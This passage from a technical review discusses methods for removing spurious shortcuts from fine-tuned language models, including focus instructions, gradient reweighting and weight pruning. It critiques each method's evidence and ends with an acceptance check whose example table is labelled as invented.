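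Researchers trained three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on inference items from three genres. Genre and correct label were independent in the training data, but in the tests a genre appeared with its assigned label in 10% to 90% of the items. The models followed the instructions well throughout. On three new genres, they still got over 80% right when told to focus on the inference task or ignore the genre. In a test of social stereotypes, they did about as well on three kinds of bias missing from the training data as on the six it included.

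It is less clear that the instructions themselves made the models robust, because the training data were already balanced, which removes the shortcut on its own. The main fine-tuned baseline was trained on the same target answers without the focus instructions, so its targets contradicted one another. Ordinary fine-tuning on the balanced data with the correct labels is a fairer comparison. Lamb and colleagues report that their method removed bias about as well as dedicated methods. The method's main advantage is therefore that users can choose the feature, and it may not make the model any more robust than simpler methods.

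The developer must annotate every example with the value of the feature and needs a label for each value. The training also teaches the model to use the shortcut on request, so a careless or malicious user could turn it on. The essential test is to run the model on conflict cases, first with no focus instruction and then with an instruction to ignore the feature that is worded differently from those in the training data. Lamb and colleagues found that paraphrasing the instruction made little difference.

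They also used MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to check for damage to other skills. Llama's score fell from 30.4% to 29.6% and Mistral's from 29.4% to 29.0%. This is weak evidence that other skills were unharmed, because MMLU questions have four options and guessing would score about 25%, so the scores had little room to fall.

### Changing the updates

Every method so far requires some knowledge of the labels or the feature. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, instead look for suspicious training examples by their gradients, which determine how an example changes the model's weights. For an example $s$, they calculate two quantities:

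- $A(s)$ is the cosine similarity between the example's gradient and the average gradient of a validation set without the shortcut. A low value means that learning from the example does little for the validation items, or makes the model worse at them.
- $R(s)$ is the share of the gradient's size that comes from the final answer, as opposed to the reasoning before it.

They combine these into a score and give each example a weight:

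$$S(s)=\max(0,\,0.3-A(s))+\max(0,\,R(s)-0.5),\qquad w(s)=e^{-3S(s)}.$$

Here $S$ is a shortcut score, not selectivity. An example with $A=-0.1$ and $R=0.8$ gets a score of $0.4+0.3=0.7$ and a weight of 0.12, so it has about an eighth of its normal influence. The method also edits the gradients of suspicious examples. It removes the part along the validation gradient when $A$ is low, and halves the part from the answer when $R$ is high.

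Cao and colleagues tested this on three artificial tasks. In one, the correct answer depended on whether two numbers added up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first was at least 5. The method raised average accuracy from 68.8% with ordinary fine-tuning to 92.5%, and accuracy on conflict cases from 19.4% to 87.9%. The best of eleven other methods reached 54.6% on conflict cases.

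There are several reasons not to expect such gains elsewhere. The model had only 3.2 million parameters, and each task had only 2,000 training examples, 70% of which followed the shortcut rule. If the rule supplied their labels, many of those labels were wrong, whereas the labels in data with an overlap shortcut are usually correct. The method also had 500 validation examples without the shortcut. None of the other methods added those examples to the training data, which would have been an obvious comparison. In the search over settings, the settings used for the main result scored 74.2% on conflict cases, well below the main result.

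The detector is also weak. Its F1 score was 0.64, but if the shortcut examples were the 70%, flagging every example would score 0.82. One of the gradient edits is questionable too. When $A$ is between 0 and 0.3, the method removes the part of the gradient that lies along the validation gradient, which is the part that would help on the validation items. When a task has the model output only "Yes" or "No", there is no reasoning to compare with the answer, so $R$ is 1 for every example and can't be used to tell them apart.

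The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. If the validation set also contains the shortcut, the method would preserve it. Testing on cases from a different source where the shortcut conflicts with the correct answer would reveal this. A developer should also compare the method with adding the validation examples to the training data.

Some methods are applied after fine-tuning. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, split the weight changes from fine-tuning into components and discard the smaller ones. On a dataset of online comments, this reduced the gap caused by a spurious feature by a factor of up to five and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, don't change the weights. They use another model to rewrite each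 input with different values of the feature, then average the predictions. This suits people who can't retrain the model, but they need to know which feature is spurious and run several predictions per item.

### An acceptance check

Whatever the method, the developer should run the same tests before and after training, and decide beforehand how much loss is acceptable. Suppose the aim is to remove an overlap shortcut from an inference model. The developer allows a loss of up to two points on ordinary items and three on an unrelated task, such as arithmetic, and requires selectivity to rise by at least 0.2. All the numbers in this table are invented:

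| Measure | Before | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 1,000 ordinary items | 90% | 89% | 89% | 90% |
| Accuracy on 400 conflict cases | 40% | 78% | 80% | 79% |
| Accuracy on their 400 entailed twins | 96% | 92% | 58% | 93% |
| Selectivity | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy on 2,000 arithmetic questions | 78% | 77% | 78% | 66% |

Model A answers "entailment" for 92% of the twins and 22% of the conflict cases, so its selectivity is 0.70.

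Only Model A passes. Model B has the best score on the conflict cases, but it achieved this by answering "non-entailment" more often whenever overlap was high, so its selectivity barely changed. This does not show up in its ordinary accuracy because few ordinary items have complete overlap. Model C has the highest selectivity but lost 12 points in arithmetic.

The unrelated task needs many questions, and the original model should score well above random guessing on it. With 2,000 questions, a difference between two scores near 78% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so Model A's one-point drop could be sampling error. With 200 questions, the margin would be about 8 points, and a serious drop could go unnoticed.

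The conflict cases should not share templates with the training data. BERT seemed to replace one shortcut with another when McCoy and colleagues trained it on HANS-like examples. The developer should also repeat the training with several random seeds, since *UNMASK*'s retraining results for BERT varied widely between runs.

If Model A was inoculated, the pairs need to be run again with the training sentence restored to the prompt. If its selectivity then drops from 0.70 to 0.15, the shortcut is still in the model, and a user's prompt that happens to resemble that sentence could trigger it.
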